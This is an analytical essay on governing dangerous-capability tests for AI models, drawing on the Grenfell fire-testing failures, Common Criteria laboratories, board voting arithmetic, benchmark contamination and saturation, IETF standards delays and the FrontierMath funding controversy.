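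Celotex, which made foam insulation, wanted to sell it for buildings over 18 metres tall. The foam could burn, so Celotex needed a whole wall containing it to pass BS 8414. The first wall failed in February 2014, and a second passed in May. For the second, Celotex had put fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards, 6 millimetres thick, over some of the temperature sensors and covered them with cladding of a different thickness and colour. BRE's report described a wall without the boards, though one of its photographs showed them. Celotex sold the foam under a new name, and builders used it on Grenfell Tower. (The inquiry had already found that another company's cladding panels were the main reason the flames spread.)

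Phil Clark, the BRE technician in charge of both tests, denied knowing about the boards, but the inquiry did not believe him. He had taken delivery of the odd panels, which made a red band across the wall, and the man who built the wall testified that nobody had tried to hide anything. The inquiry also found that Clark had advised Celotex on how to improve its wall after the first failure.

But the inquiry found no evidence that Clark had anything to gain personally. BRE had never trained him in impartiality, and his managers had never discussed with him where advice to a customer should stop. The inquiry concluded that BRE had gradually moved closer to its clients and wanted to help them solve their problems, and that "scientific rigour and independence were sacrificed in favour of financial sustainability."

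Kingspan, another manufacturer, also benefited. In 2007 a wall containing its K15 insulation failed a fire test disastrously, and BRE staff told the company privately that the insulation had kept burning after the flame source was out. Kingspan did not want this in the report, so BRE wrote only that the wall as a whole had not met the criteria.

The national accreditation body, UKAS, was supposed to check BRE's work. Between 2008 and 2016 it watched one BS 8414 test. After the Grenfell Tower fire, a UKAS assessor wrote a critical report on BRE's past work. BRE objected, and UKAS replaced the report with a milder version without consulting the assessor, then withdrew that version too. UKAS's strongest sanction was to suspend or withdraw BRE's accreditation, which is voluntary.

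The government was also one of BRE's customers. After privatisation, the department responsible for building rules bought research and fire investigations from BRE under contract and made it clear that BRE should not volunteer policy advice, so it received only the advice it paid for. The department had no fire scientists of its own. In 2001 BRE tested aluminium panels with polyethylene cores, the type later fitted to Grenfell Tower, and did not clearly warn the department how dangerously they burned. The department never published the results.

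### How far was privatisation to blame?

The inquiry found that the privatisation had not helped the system to work and that BRE's relationship with the department became "less beneficial" once BRE had to operate commercially. It also held the department responsible for deciding what advice to buy. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings* went much further, saying the inquiry had portrayed BRE as "utterly corrupted by commercialisation". Keating Chambers' *The Grenfell Tower Phase 2* stressed that BRE depended on its clients for revenue.

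However, BRE had made serious mistakes while the government still owned it. In April 1991 a fire climbed all eleven storeys of Knowsley Heights, a tower block in Merseyside. BRE's report on the fire did not mention that the cladding panels could burn. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the investigators had probably wrongly taken the panels' Class 0 rating, a good rating for their surface, as proof that the panels were non-combustible. A government note written six days after the fire recorded a request from the department's press office to play it down.

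Public officials could also be careless in dealing with manufacturers. A council's building-control office copied the key wording of its certificate for the Celotex foam from a Celotex email, including a typing error.

Privatisation probably added to BRE's existing weaknesses. BRE now had to keep customers, and it no longer felt a duty to volunteer bad news. The inquiry found the same commercial conflict at the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products, and called it the root of the problem there. This supports the view that commercial pressure affected BRE, but nobody can know how a state-owned BRE would have treated Celotex.

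This case is a closer analogy for AI than Ada or SQL, where bad products mainly hurt their buyers. BRE's mistakes endangered tenants, who had not bought the fire tests and had no say in how BRE ran them.

### Common Criteria laboratories

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, places commercial laboratories under government oversight. As *sec-certs* (2023) explains, the applicant chooses the requirements its product must meet, usually from a "protection profile", a ready-made set for a common type of product such as a smart card. A laboratory then checks the product against those requirements.

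The vendor also chooses the laboratory and pays it. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) called this a clear conflict of interest, since vendors will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or works faster. As safeguards, a government body licenses the laboratories and can revoke a licence, and it grants the certificate after reading the laboratory's report.

The researchers knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. *Certification and Evaluation*, by Anderson and Fuloria, reported the same reluctance to punish, but Ross Anderson co-wrote both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation. Both papers are also old, and a government may have revoked a licence since.

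A government that vouches for laboratories has a reason not to find fault with them, which helps to explain the reluctance. Anderson and Fuloria give an example. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected to French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers work, because they thought the designs were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the result. Challenging it would have cast doubt on the laboratories the government licensed.

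Strict laboratory testing also can't make up for a bad standard. According to Anderson and Fuloria, American standards for high-security locks required a lock to resist picking for a set time but did not mention "bumping", a technique that opened most such locks on the market. The vendors had in effect written the standards, and had included tests for attacks they could already handle.

Defenders of commercial laboratories have some good points. When the NSA evaluated products itself, vendors often waited two to three years. Murdoch and colleagues accepted that there were good economic reasons to open the work to a market. Even Shapiro, a critic of the American scheme, told GCN (2007), a government computing magazine, that the scheme was fundamentally sound except that it lacked a feedback loop. But he saw no evidence so far that it was worth the money.

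Mary Ann Davidson, Oracle's chief security officer, replied to the critics in GCN's *In defense of common criteria* (2007), arguing that the value of such assurance depends on how far a vendor embraces it. This is plausible, since preparing for an evaluation may improve a product even if the laboratory isn't strict. But Oracle had used its certificates in a campaign that called its products "unbreakable", and others soon found several flaws in those products.

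A British case also gives some support for government oversight. Banks used card terminals described as "Common Criteria evaluated", although a criminal could tap one of them by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminals, but no government body had certified them, and the banks' trade association kept the report and the laboratory's name secret. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the Common Criteria scheme in Britain, disclaimed responsibility. A government check seems worth having if the government also publishes the reports and protects the scheme's name from misuse.

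Under the White House accord, no public body licenses the auditors or approves their work. In November Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) called for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Auditors would gain from such rules, but the Common Criteria laboratories had complained of losing business in this way. Murdoch and colleagues suggested that where outsiders have to rely on a certificate, the manufacturer perhaps shouldn't be able to choose the laboratory freely. That condition applies to nearly every test of dangerous abilities.

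### Rules for staff and tests

A steward needs rules for its staff as well as its board. Phil Clark was a technician, so no division of board seats would have stopped the second Celotex test.

First, the organisation that writes the tests shouldn't run them for paying customers, and neither test writers nor testers should coach developers on how to get a better result. BRE had its own method and criteria to defend, customers to please, and no second laboratory to compare itself with. Separating the roles makes it harder for test writers to learn of faults, because the people who run a test usually notice them first. The steward should require testers to report every fault they find, including those a developer would rather keep quiet.

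Developers shouldn't decide what a test covers either. Microsoft once had Windows NT evaluated only for diskless computers, which few customers used. Regulators can also make the scope too narrow on their own. The Center for Democracy and Technology believes this happened with a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

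A developer may still have a fair reason to ask for an unusual set-up. In *Compliance, Criminality, and Climate Change Policy in the Grenfell Tower Fire*, the legal scholar Campbell criticised the inquiry for failing to distinguish properly between forms of non-compliance by manufacturers. He was not criticising its findings on BRE, but a steward needs to make such distinctions too. A developer that openly asks for a shorter time limit is making a request, which the steward can refuse or label as unofficial, whereas one that secretly changes the model for the test is cheating. To tell the two apart, the tester has to record the exact model, tools, time limit and number of attempts itself rather than copy them from the developer's paperwork.

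Conflicts of interest are harder to spot in AI than in building materials, because many researchers own shares in a former employer. The steward should publish any shares in developers that board members and senior staff hold, and any grants or fees they receive from developers. Anyone whose former employer has a model near the pass mark should not take part in decisions on that mark. A member should also count as developer-paid if their organisation gets more than, say, 10% of its income from developers. The steward should set this threshold before anyone knows whom it will exclude, which matters more than the exact figure.

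Barring people hired from developers from any work on their former employer's models for a year is more practical than banning such hires, which would leave the steward short of people who understand the models. The steward's own staff should lose access to hidden questions as soon as they start discussing a job with a developer. Moves between a steward and its government need watching too. Brian Martin worked for BRE for nine years while also on part-time loan to the department, and later ran the department's fire guidance from day to day. The inquiry thought such a link might have brought warnings to the department, but it did not.

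Staff also need a way to publish their disagreement. In 1999 fire spread up the cladding of Garnock Court, a block in Irvine, Scotland. BRE tested the panels for the local council and found it highly unlikely that they had ever met the required Class 0 rating, but it left this finding out of its August 2000 report to the government. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry thought the omission was probably deliberate but could not establish who was responsible or why. If testers had a right to attach a signed note to any report, anyone who wanted to remove a finding would at least have to do so openly. The UKAS assessor could have used the same right.

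Developers could use dissenting notes in appeals, and some of the notes would be wrong. Board members should publish their votes and reasons too, omitting any hidden questions. Outsiders can then see whether certain members always oppose changes that would hurt a particular company.

### Counting votes on a 15-seat board

Suppose the steward has the following board, and its charter requires ten votes to change a test.

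| Seats | Members | Main source of their income |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers | Developers |
| 2 | Audit firms | Developers, through audit fees |
| 2 | University researchers | Universities and grants |
| 2 | A hospital operator and an insurer | Patients and policyholders |
| 2 | Civil society groups | Donors |
| 2 | Government officials | Government |
| 1 | Independent chair | The steward |

The developers hold four of the 15 seats, so the other eleven members can pass a change without them. But when a change needs *k* votes on a board of *n* seats, any *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it. Changes here need 10 votes, so 15 − 10 + 1 = 6 members can block one, and the four developers can reach that number by voting with the two auditors.

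The board now votes on whether to allow three attempts per program instead of one. The six vote against the change and the other nine members vote for it, so it fails by one vote. A model that would have scored 66 with three attempts, enough to set off the alarm, still scores 30.

The two auditors may side with developers without being told to, because each knows that voting to delay a client's release could lose it the next contract. If each has an independent 50% chance of siding with its clients, both will do so a quarter of the time. Because they face the same pressure, both will probably side with clients more often than that. If they always voted the same way, the developers could block half of all changes. Blocking changes may be all the developers need, since an old protocol tends to underestimate new models.

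Absences make the change even harder to pass. Suppose both auditors vote for it and each of the nine other supporters independently attends 90% of the time. With eleven supporters, the change can pass with one absence but not two, so its probability of passing is 0.9⁹ + 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸, or about 77%. If one auditor votes against it, all nine must attend, and the probability drops to 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Letting absent members vote in writing would easily solve this.

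The board could require fewer votes or give developers fewer seats. In the table, an ally is a member whom developers do not pay.

| Developer-paid seats | Votes needed | Allies needed to block a change | Allies needed to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Lowering the requirement to eight votes removes the veto held by the six developer-paid members, but they would then need only two allies to weaken a test. Cutting the number of developer-paid seats makes it harder for developers both to block changes and to pass them. With three such seats and a ten-vote requirement, developers would have to persuade three other members to block a change and seven to pass one.

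Conflict-of-interest rules can block a decision if the charter requires approval from two-thirds of all members, or ten of fifteen. If the four developers and both auditors step aside because the decision affects their own or their clients' models, only nine members can vote, so stepping aside has the same effect as voting against. The charter should instead require two-thirds of the members entitled to vote, which would be six of the nine.

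Four of those nine members could then block a change, so the risk of capture would now come from the government. It could reach four votes through two officials, a chair appointed by the minister and a researcher who depends on a ministry grant. A charter should therefore limit how many seats any one funder or appointer controls, including the government that set up the steward. It should count a seat as controlled by whoever can dismiss or defund the member.

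Another option is to require eight votes to make a test stricter and ten to make it more lenient. To decide which threshold applies, the steward could run its reference models under the old and new protocols and see which protocol produces more alarms. Over time this rule would lead to more false alarms, so it makes sense only where missing a dangerous model would be much worse than delaying a harmless one.

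### Would developers walk away?

Developers can share their technical knowledge without a vote on the board. They can object that a board with so few of them would write worse tests that nobody used, and they are partly right about the quality. Outsiders might unknowingly choose a setting that severely impairs a new model, and only its maker would know. But developers can point out such problems by commenting on drafts, sending engineers to a technical committee and appealing errors. If the steward publishes the comments, other experts can answer them, which they can't do when an engineer makes the same point privately to a colleague on the board.

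The risk to adoption is more serious. While testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the board can ignore the test or look for a friendlier steward. The Common Criteria offer a little evidence that companies don't always leave when they lose influence. In August 2007 GCN reported that some companies felt they had less say in the American scheme after changes in its leadership. By then NIST, which had once run the scheme with the NSA, only accredited the laboratories. Oracle was still defending the scheme that October, and probably had a commercial reason to, because federal buyers required certificates for some security products. No comparable buyer yet requires a particular AI test.

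Wide adoption isn't worth much if the test is too easy, though. Anderson and Fuloria cite Ben Edelman's 2006 study of TRUSTe, an industry scheme that certified websites as trustworthy. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be malicious as random ones, apparently because bad operators found it easier to get a certificate than to behave well. An easy AI test could attract the wrong developers in the same way, which would justify the Center for Democracy and Technology's worry that badly designed assessment might protect AI companies more than the public.

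While the test is voluntary, a sensible compromise would be to give developers three of the 15 votes on the protocol and test software, where their knowledge is most useful. Any auditor they pay would count against those three. Developers should have no vote on the pass mark or the hidden questions. If a law or a large buyer later makes the test compulsory, the steward will no longer need to offer votes to attract developers, and could replace their votes with a right to comment and appeal.

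## Keeping the tests up to date

A steward with a well-balanced board can still be too slow to update its tests. An AI test can go out of date within months, and if every fix needs a full consultation, the steward will spend part of each year running a test it knows is outdated.

### Why AI tests age

Contamination can begin as soon as a test is public, because developers train their models on much of the internet. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and developers were soon quoting their scores on it whenever they launched a model. In February 2026, 18 months after the release, OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that all the leading models the company tested could reproduce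 the original fix or details of the problem statement for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

The benchmark also contained mistakes. Engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the automatic checks rejected correct answers. If no honest answer could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9% and were improving slowly, so the apparent limit on their ability was probably due in large part to faults in the benchmark.

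Saturation is common too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap, and the paper counts a benchmark as highly saturated at 0.7 or more.

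The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated standard errors. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For example, the best model might score 97 on the invented cyber test of 100 programs and the fifth-best 93. Using all 100 programs, the gap has a standard error of about 3.1 points and the index is 0.18. Using the square root, the standard error is 9.7 points and the index is 0.84, so the same scores count as highly saturated. When the researchers used full sizes, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but 82% of the benchmarks moved to a different one of the five saturation bands. A steward should use the ordinary standard error for its own decisions.

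Benchmarks over five years old were saturated more often than those under two (55% against 43%), but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when a test has more questions. Hiding the questions made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

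The harms a test is meant to detect can also change. A test with one planted flaw per program will miss a new danger if attackers start combining several small flaws that are harmless on their own. A benchmark developer gave a medical example, the bad advice about drugs such as Ozempic that has recently become common online. A model could get a perfect score on an older test of medical advice without being asked about these drugs.

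For a test that flags models scoring above a threshold, the most dangerous kind of ageing is failing to cover new kinds of attack. If every new model scores 97 and the threshold is 50, the test still flags them all, although the score no longer shows which models need the strongest safeguards. Contamination raises scores and causes false alarms, which developers will be quick to report. But when a test misses a new kind of attack, dangerous models score low, and nobody who sees the result has a reason to challenge it.

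### Who maintains safety benchmarks now?

Often nobody keeps the tests up to date. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018 and classed the code repositories of 137 of them (70%) as stale. The paper doesn't define "stale", which could mean six months without a change or three years, and unchanged code may still work.

Whether a benchmark's code runs is one measure of how well it is maintained. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that 61% of the safety benchmark repositories in its sample needed changes before they would run. If researchers each make their own repairs, they may end up running slightly different tests and publishing the scores under the same benchmark name.

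For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked five developers of safety benchmarks how they kept their benchmarks current. Only one updated his regularly. He assumed that models would soon learn any published question, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The other four had changed nothing since publication and had no plans to. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it, and another had trouble getting new data.

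Five people are too few to show how common this is, especially since the researchers found them through their own contacts and social media. Their work also covered subjects such as mental health and bias, where experts disagree more about what counts as harm than they would about a software flaw. But their reasons are believable, because maintenance takes time and money and they had little incentive to do it. By contrast, participants from industry said that company staff constantly adapt internal tests using records of how people use the product, so developers evidently can keep a test current when they need the results.

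A steward with steady funding can pay for maintenance and can learn who uses a test by asking users to register. It may still be slow to update tests if everyone has to agree.

### Simcoe's study of internet standards

The best measurement of that delay comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that computers use to exchange data. Its early members were mostly academic and government researchers. Companies joined as the internet became a business, and the private-sector share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, examined whether this had slowed down the work between 1993 and 2003. (The figures here are from the manuscript. The *American Economic Review* published Simcoe's article in 2012.)

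The study starts with a bargaining model. Each committee member has a design, and only one design can become the standard. In every round, members pay the cost of taking part and may come up with a better design. The member with the best design then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, perhaps with a concession such as cheap patent licences. Rounds continue until everyone accepts an offer.

Some waiting is worthwhile in this model because the designs improve. If members cared only about quality, they would stop once another round would probably do more harm than good. But the member whose design is chosen also gets private benefits, such as royalties or not having to redesign its products, so the others hold out in the hope of having the best design next time. If concessions were worth as much to the losers as the winner gave up, the winner could use them to secure agreement and the committee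 would still stop at the right time. They are usually worth less than that, so the bargaining goes on too long. The delay should grow when the private benefits are larger or when concessions lose more of their value.

To test this, Simcoe had to separate fights over who wins from ordinary causes of delay, such as difficult technology. The IETF also publishes informational and experimental documents, which go through the same review as standards, often in the same working group. Companies have little reason to fight over these documents because the IETF doesn't endorse them as standards. If companies had simply joined the groups with the hardest problems, the standards and the other documents should both have taken longer in those groups. Fights over who wins should have delayed only the standards.

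Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on a working group's email list that had .com or .net addresses, and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. The main estimate compares 773 standards with 393 of the other documents. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any change for the other documents. The private-sector share in working groups rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of about 234 days, or eight months. A typical standard took 774 days.

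Other versions of the calculation gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, so the delay for 30 points could be from about four months to a year. The delay was longest for standards close to the applications people use, where the technology was changing fastest.

The gap between standards and other documents was about five months wider for proposals from university and non-profit authors than for companies' proposals. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise, since a university can't trade a concession on one standard for support on another. Civil society members of an AI steward would probably have the same disadvantage, even with full voting rights.

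### Was the delay a cost?

Simcoe's comparison can't prove that commercial conflict caused the whole delay, because companies were not randomly assigned to working groups. The comparison accounts for anything that slowed both kinds of document equally, but not for other factors that came with the companies and slowed only standards. For example, engineers may have checked a standard more carefully if thousands of products were going to depend on it.

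Authors could also avoid a fight by publishing a contested proposal as an experimental document instead of a standard. To account for this, Simcoe used the wording of first drafts, since words such as "must" and "shall" suggest that the author was aiming for a standard. The estimate then rose to 12.3 days per point, but with much more uncertainty. If the method is sound, the switch to experimental documents had probably hidden some of the delay.

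The result is not an argument for excluding companies. The email addresses are a proxy for the money at stake, which would remain even if a steward removed a few company representatives from a committee. The limits on developers' votes discussed in the previous section have to be justified by the risk of capture.

Some of the delay may have improved the standards. In earlier drafts of the study, Simcoe found that other documents later cited the slower standards more often, but found no such link for the informational and experimental documents. This fits the idea that longer bargaining produces better standards, but important standards may both take longer and attract more citations.

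The protocol for an AI test could benefit from slow review, because each round of comments may reveal a mistake. But delay can make the test's hidden questions less useful, since they can leak and models keep improving.

### Eight months in AI

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard questions from many academic subjects, illustrate how much can change during such a delay. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a rise of 66 points in about 22 months. At that average pace, the best score would rise by about 23 points in 234 days.

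The two scores come from different conditions. Fable 5.2 could use tools and ran at its highest effort setting, so some of the rise may reflect the set-up rather than the model. But in Anthropic's own results with tools, the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 65.6%, nearly nine points less than Fable 5.2.

Internet protocols are only an analogy, so the 234-day figure is not a forecast for an AI steward. The IETF's members were choosing designs that companies would build into products, whereas a steward's board chooses how to measure products that already exist, and the sums of money are different. Still, even Simcoe's shortest estimate, about four months, would be long enough for a set of questions to become too easy for a new model.

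### Two speeds

A steward can avoid most of this problem by making some decisions more quickly than others. Definitions and protocols should go through slow consensus, because people rely on them for years and every change makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. A small expert group should decide quickly which questions to use and when to retire a test. The time limits below are suggestions for the invented cyber test.

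| Decision | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures and what counts as success | Full board, after open consultation | Review every two years |
| Protocol, including rules on time, tools and attempts | Full board, after open consultation | Review every year |
| Correcting an answer key | Expert group | 7 days |
| Replacing a leaked or faulty program | Expert group | 30 days |
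| Adding harder programs | Expert group | 90 days |
| Suspending a version of the test | Expert group | 2 days |
| Retiring a version of the test | Expert group, with a right of appeal | 30 days |

The expert group could have five members, including a statistician and someone who investigates real attacks. Developers should not pay any of them. All five would need access to the hidden programs, which most of the board would never see.

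There is a good case for taking definitions slowly. Solanke found that benchmark designers use the same words for quite different measurements. For example, a "safety score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information in one benchmark, and is a weighted measure of medical safety in another. Anthropic's table of results for Fable 5.2 includes a row for a cyber benchmark called CyScenarioBench, with a note that each company's scores come from different tasks, so readers can't tell from that row which company has the more capable model. An expert group couldn't fix this by adding questions every week, because the companies first have to agree on what they are all measuring.

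It is harder to decide who should maintain the protocols, because some details, such as the time limit per program, go out of date quickly. The board could agree on a rule instead of a number, for example to keep doubling the limit until another doubling adds less than 3 points to the average score of several reference models. If they average 38 points with 30 minutes, 52 with an hour and 54 with two hours, the limit should be an hour. The expert group can repeat that calculation every few months without the board having to debate the limit again.

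The steward could also publish a new protocol as an experiment, as the IETF does with some of its documents, and let testers use it alongside the official one. Scores from the experimental protocol would not set off the alarm, so developers would have less reason to delay the protocol. The board would also have real results by the time it voted. But a dangerous model might score high only under the experimental protocol, so the government should see those scores as well.

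### When to revise or withdraw a test

The steward should set most of its reasons for retiring a test before anyone knows whose model will benefit. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven possible reasons, including saturation, contamination, frequent errors and tasks that no longer matter. It recommends publishing a report with the evidence, an alternative test and advice on how to read old scores, then notifying the main users. The benchmark's developers and other affected parties could appeal, and independent experts would sit on a review board.

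They set no numerical thresholds, so a steward has to choose its own. These would be reasonable for a test with 100 programs:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| A hidden program leaks | Stop scoring it at once and replace it within 30 days |
| Fewer than 70 sound programs remain | Suspend the test until there are enough replacements |
| Five or more programs have confirmed errors | Publish a corrected version and rescore the reference models |
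| The five best models all score above 90 and within 6 points of each other | Add harder programs |
| Two real attacks use a technique that no program covers | Write new programs and ask the board to review the definition |
| 18 months have passed since the last full review | Let the version expire unless the group renews it |

Most of the figures follow from the size of the test. With 70 programs, the standard error of a score near the pass mark rises from 5 points to about 6. Five faulty programs can move a score by up to 5 points. Near the top of the scale, chance alone could explain a 6-point gap between two models. The 18-month figure matches the useful life of SWE-bench Verified, which is only one case.

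If the best models are tied at 30, the programs are probably not too easy. The models may be equally weak, or the protocol may be limiting all their scores, for instance by allowing too little time. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. The expert group should try a more generous set-up before it changes any programs.

Errors can also cluster in one part of a test. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a study of MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, that found errors in 6.5% of questions overall but in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. A steward that looked only at the overall error rate might keep using a virology score that meant almost nothing. Checking each subject separately would let it withdraw the virology questions and keep the rest.

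Withdrawing a test of dangerous abilities is riskier than withdrawing an ordinary benchmark, because it removes a warning that a model may be dangerous. A developer whose next model is likely to trigger that warning would welcome the test's withdrawal. The old version should therefore stay in force until the new one is running, unless its scores have become meaningless. In that case, the government should treat new models as if they had reached the pass mark until it can test them. This would be hard on a developer with a harmless model, but would also give every developer a reason to want the replacement finished quickly.

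### Fast decisions and scrutiny

An expert group could weaken a test by changing only its questions. Suppose a model finds 52% of the flaws in the current 100 programs, which gives it a score of 52 and triggers the alarm set at 50. The group then replaces 20 typical programs with new ones containing a kind of flaw the model finds only 35% of the time. The model's expected score falls to 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 35, or 48.6, which is too low to trigger the alarm. This happens without a board vote or any change to the protocol or the pass mark.

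The retirement of SWE-bench Verified was fast and probably right. OpenAI published detailed evidence, some of it showing that its own models had seen the answers. But OpenAI had also released the benchmark, competed on it, decided when to abandon it and recommended the replacement. Another company could retire a benchmark this way the month after a rival overtook it. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public page for the benchmark, labeled "Flawed" (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*). A label like this warns readers without hiding the old results, and a steward could add one the day it finds a problem, before deciding whether to retire the test.

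European standards bodies have tried a shortcut on a much larger scale. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The standards were due by August 2025, but in April of that year Euronews (2025) reported that the work would continue into 2026. In October the two organisations asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the drafts would still go to the working groups for comment and then to public consultation. But if the consultation went well, there would be no final vote, and any comments would be addressed only in the next version.

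MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reported that leaders of several of the AI standards asked for the consensus process back. In an opinion piece for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Peter Brown called the small group less accountable and wrote that the main international committee on AI standards had paused its parallel work with the Europeans. Brown favours consensus standards and thinks regulators should not dictate their timetable, so he was unlikely to welcome the change. CEN and CENELEC had a reasonable defence, since companies needed the standards to comply with a law that already existed.

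Still, they used the fast procedure for the kind of document that most needs broad agreement. Companies may organise their work around these standards for years, so a mistake in one would be much harder to fix than a bad test question.

An AI steward can let its expert group act first, provided others can check the decision soon afterwards. Within a week, the group should publish how many programs it changed, what kinds of flaws they contain and why it changed them, which it can do without revealing the programs. Regularly rotating the secret questions would make unusual changes easier to notice. The group should also run the reference models on the old and new programs. In the example above, an unexplained drop of 3 or 4 points across several models would show that the test had become harder to set off.

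The board should then confirm or reject each important change within 90 days, under its usual voting rules. A developer could appeal in the meantime, but the change would stay in force. San Joaquin and colleagues describe a similar sequence in an invented case about a chemistry benchmark. A government institute urgently withdraws the benchmark and only afterwards tells the university group that created it. The group appeals, learns what needs fixing and submits a better version, which the institute recommends.

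Under a 90-day limit, if rejecting a change automatically brought back the old test, board members who wanted a weaker test could restore leaked programs by voting against the replacements. The charter should say that a leaked program never returns. If the board rejects the replacement, the expert group has to write another one.

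## Guarding hidden test questions

A steward that has to replace every leaked program has a strong incentive to prevent leaks. But the more tightly it guards its questions, the harder it is for outsiders to judge their quality. It has to keep the test secret enough for the results to be valid while giving outsiders enough access to check it.

Publishing test questions and hiding them both carry risks. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 13% on GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems modelled on a popular public benchmark, according to Cruz and Aji's *LLM Olympiad* (2026). Those models had probably learned from the public questions. FrontierMath, a harder mathematics benchmark, keeps nearly all its questions hidden, and a 2026 audit found errors in 42% of them. The questions had also been less hidden than most people thought.

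### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), more than 60 mathematicians helped write the hundreds of original problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days, and no model could solve more than 2% of them. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email about the problems. Many people concluded that only Epoch would ever hold the problems.

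In fact OpenAI had paid for them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- It has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch decided to hold back.
- Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch may not share the questions or answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing.
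- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement publicly.

Epoch asked for that permission before the November launch and got it shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 25%. A new version of the benchmark's paper then acknowledged OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company, and the new one did not state who owned the problems or who could see them. Those details came out only after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors had not been told about the funding.

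Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder, replied there that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. In its defence, he said that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder, that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and that AI companies benefit from an uncontaminated test. In its formal statement, Epoch added that it had approached several funders and that a benchmark on this scale needs substantial resources. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems. Epoch was still preparing those problems, although Besiroglu's reply had read as if they already existed.

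The contract only partly explains Epoch's silence. Epoch says it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them were never told.

Critics also wanted OpenAI to put in writing its promise not to train on the questions. One contributor doubted this would help, because nobody outside OpenAI could check and people often train on data without noticing. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit without training on the questions, by repeatedly using them to choose between versions of a model. This seems the more serious complaint, because OpenAI could have kept its promise and still had an advantage over every other company.

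Epoch has since added a conflict-of-interest statement and promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they start. It now publishes how many problems OpenAI can see. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. But OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and Epoch's formal statement did not mention the promise about training.

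### Errors that few people could see

At the launch, Epoch estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 5% of problems contained an error. In June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same, but all their scores rose, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Unless the sample was tiny, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 5% and 42%. The early reviewers probably missed mistakes, or the later audit applied a stricter standard.

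Secrecy can't have helped anyone find the errors, because few mathematicians could see the questions. But publishing the questions doesn't guarantee that somebody will spot them. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI reported its faults. One of FrontierMath's few public problems was wrong too, and several models had been solving the misstated version correctly without getting credit. If several strong models agree on an answer that doesn't match the key, a steward can treat that as an easy warning sign and have someone check the key.

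### Separate holders, access logs and rotation

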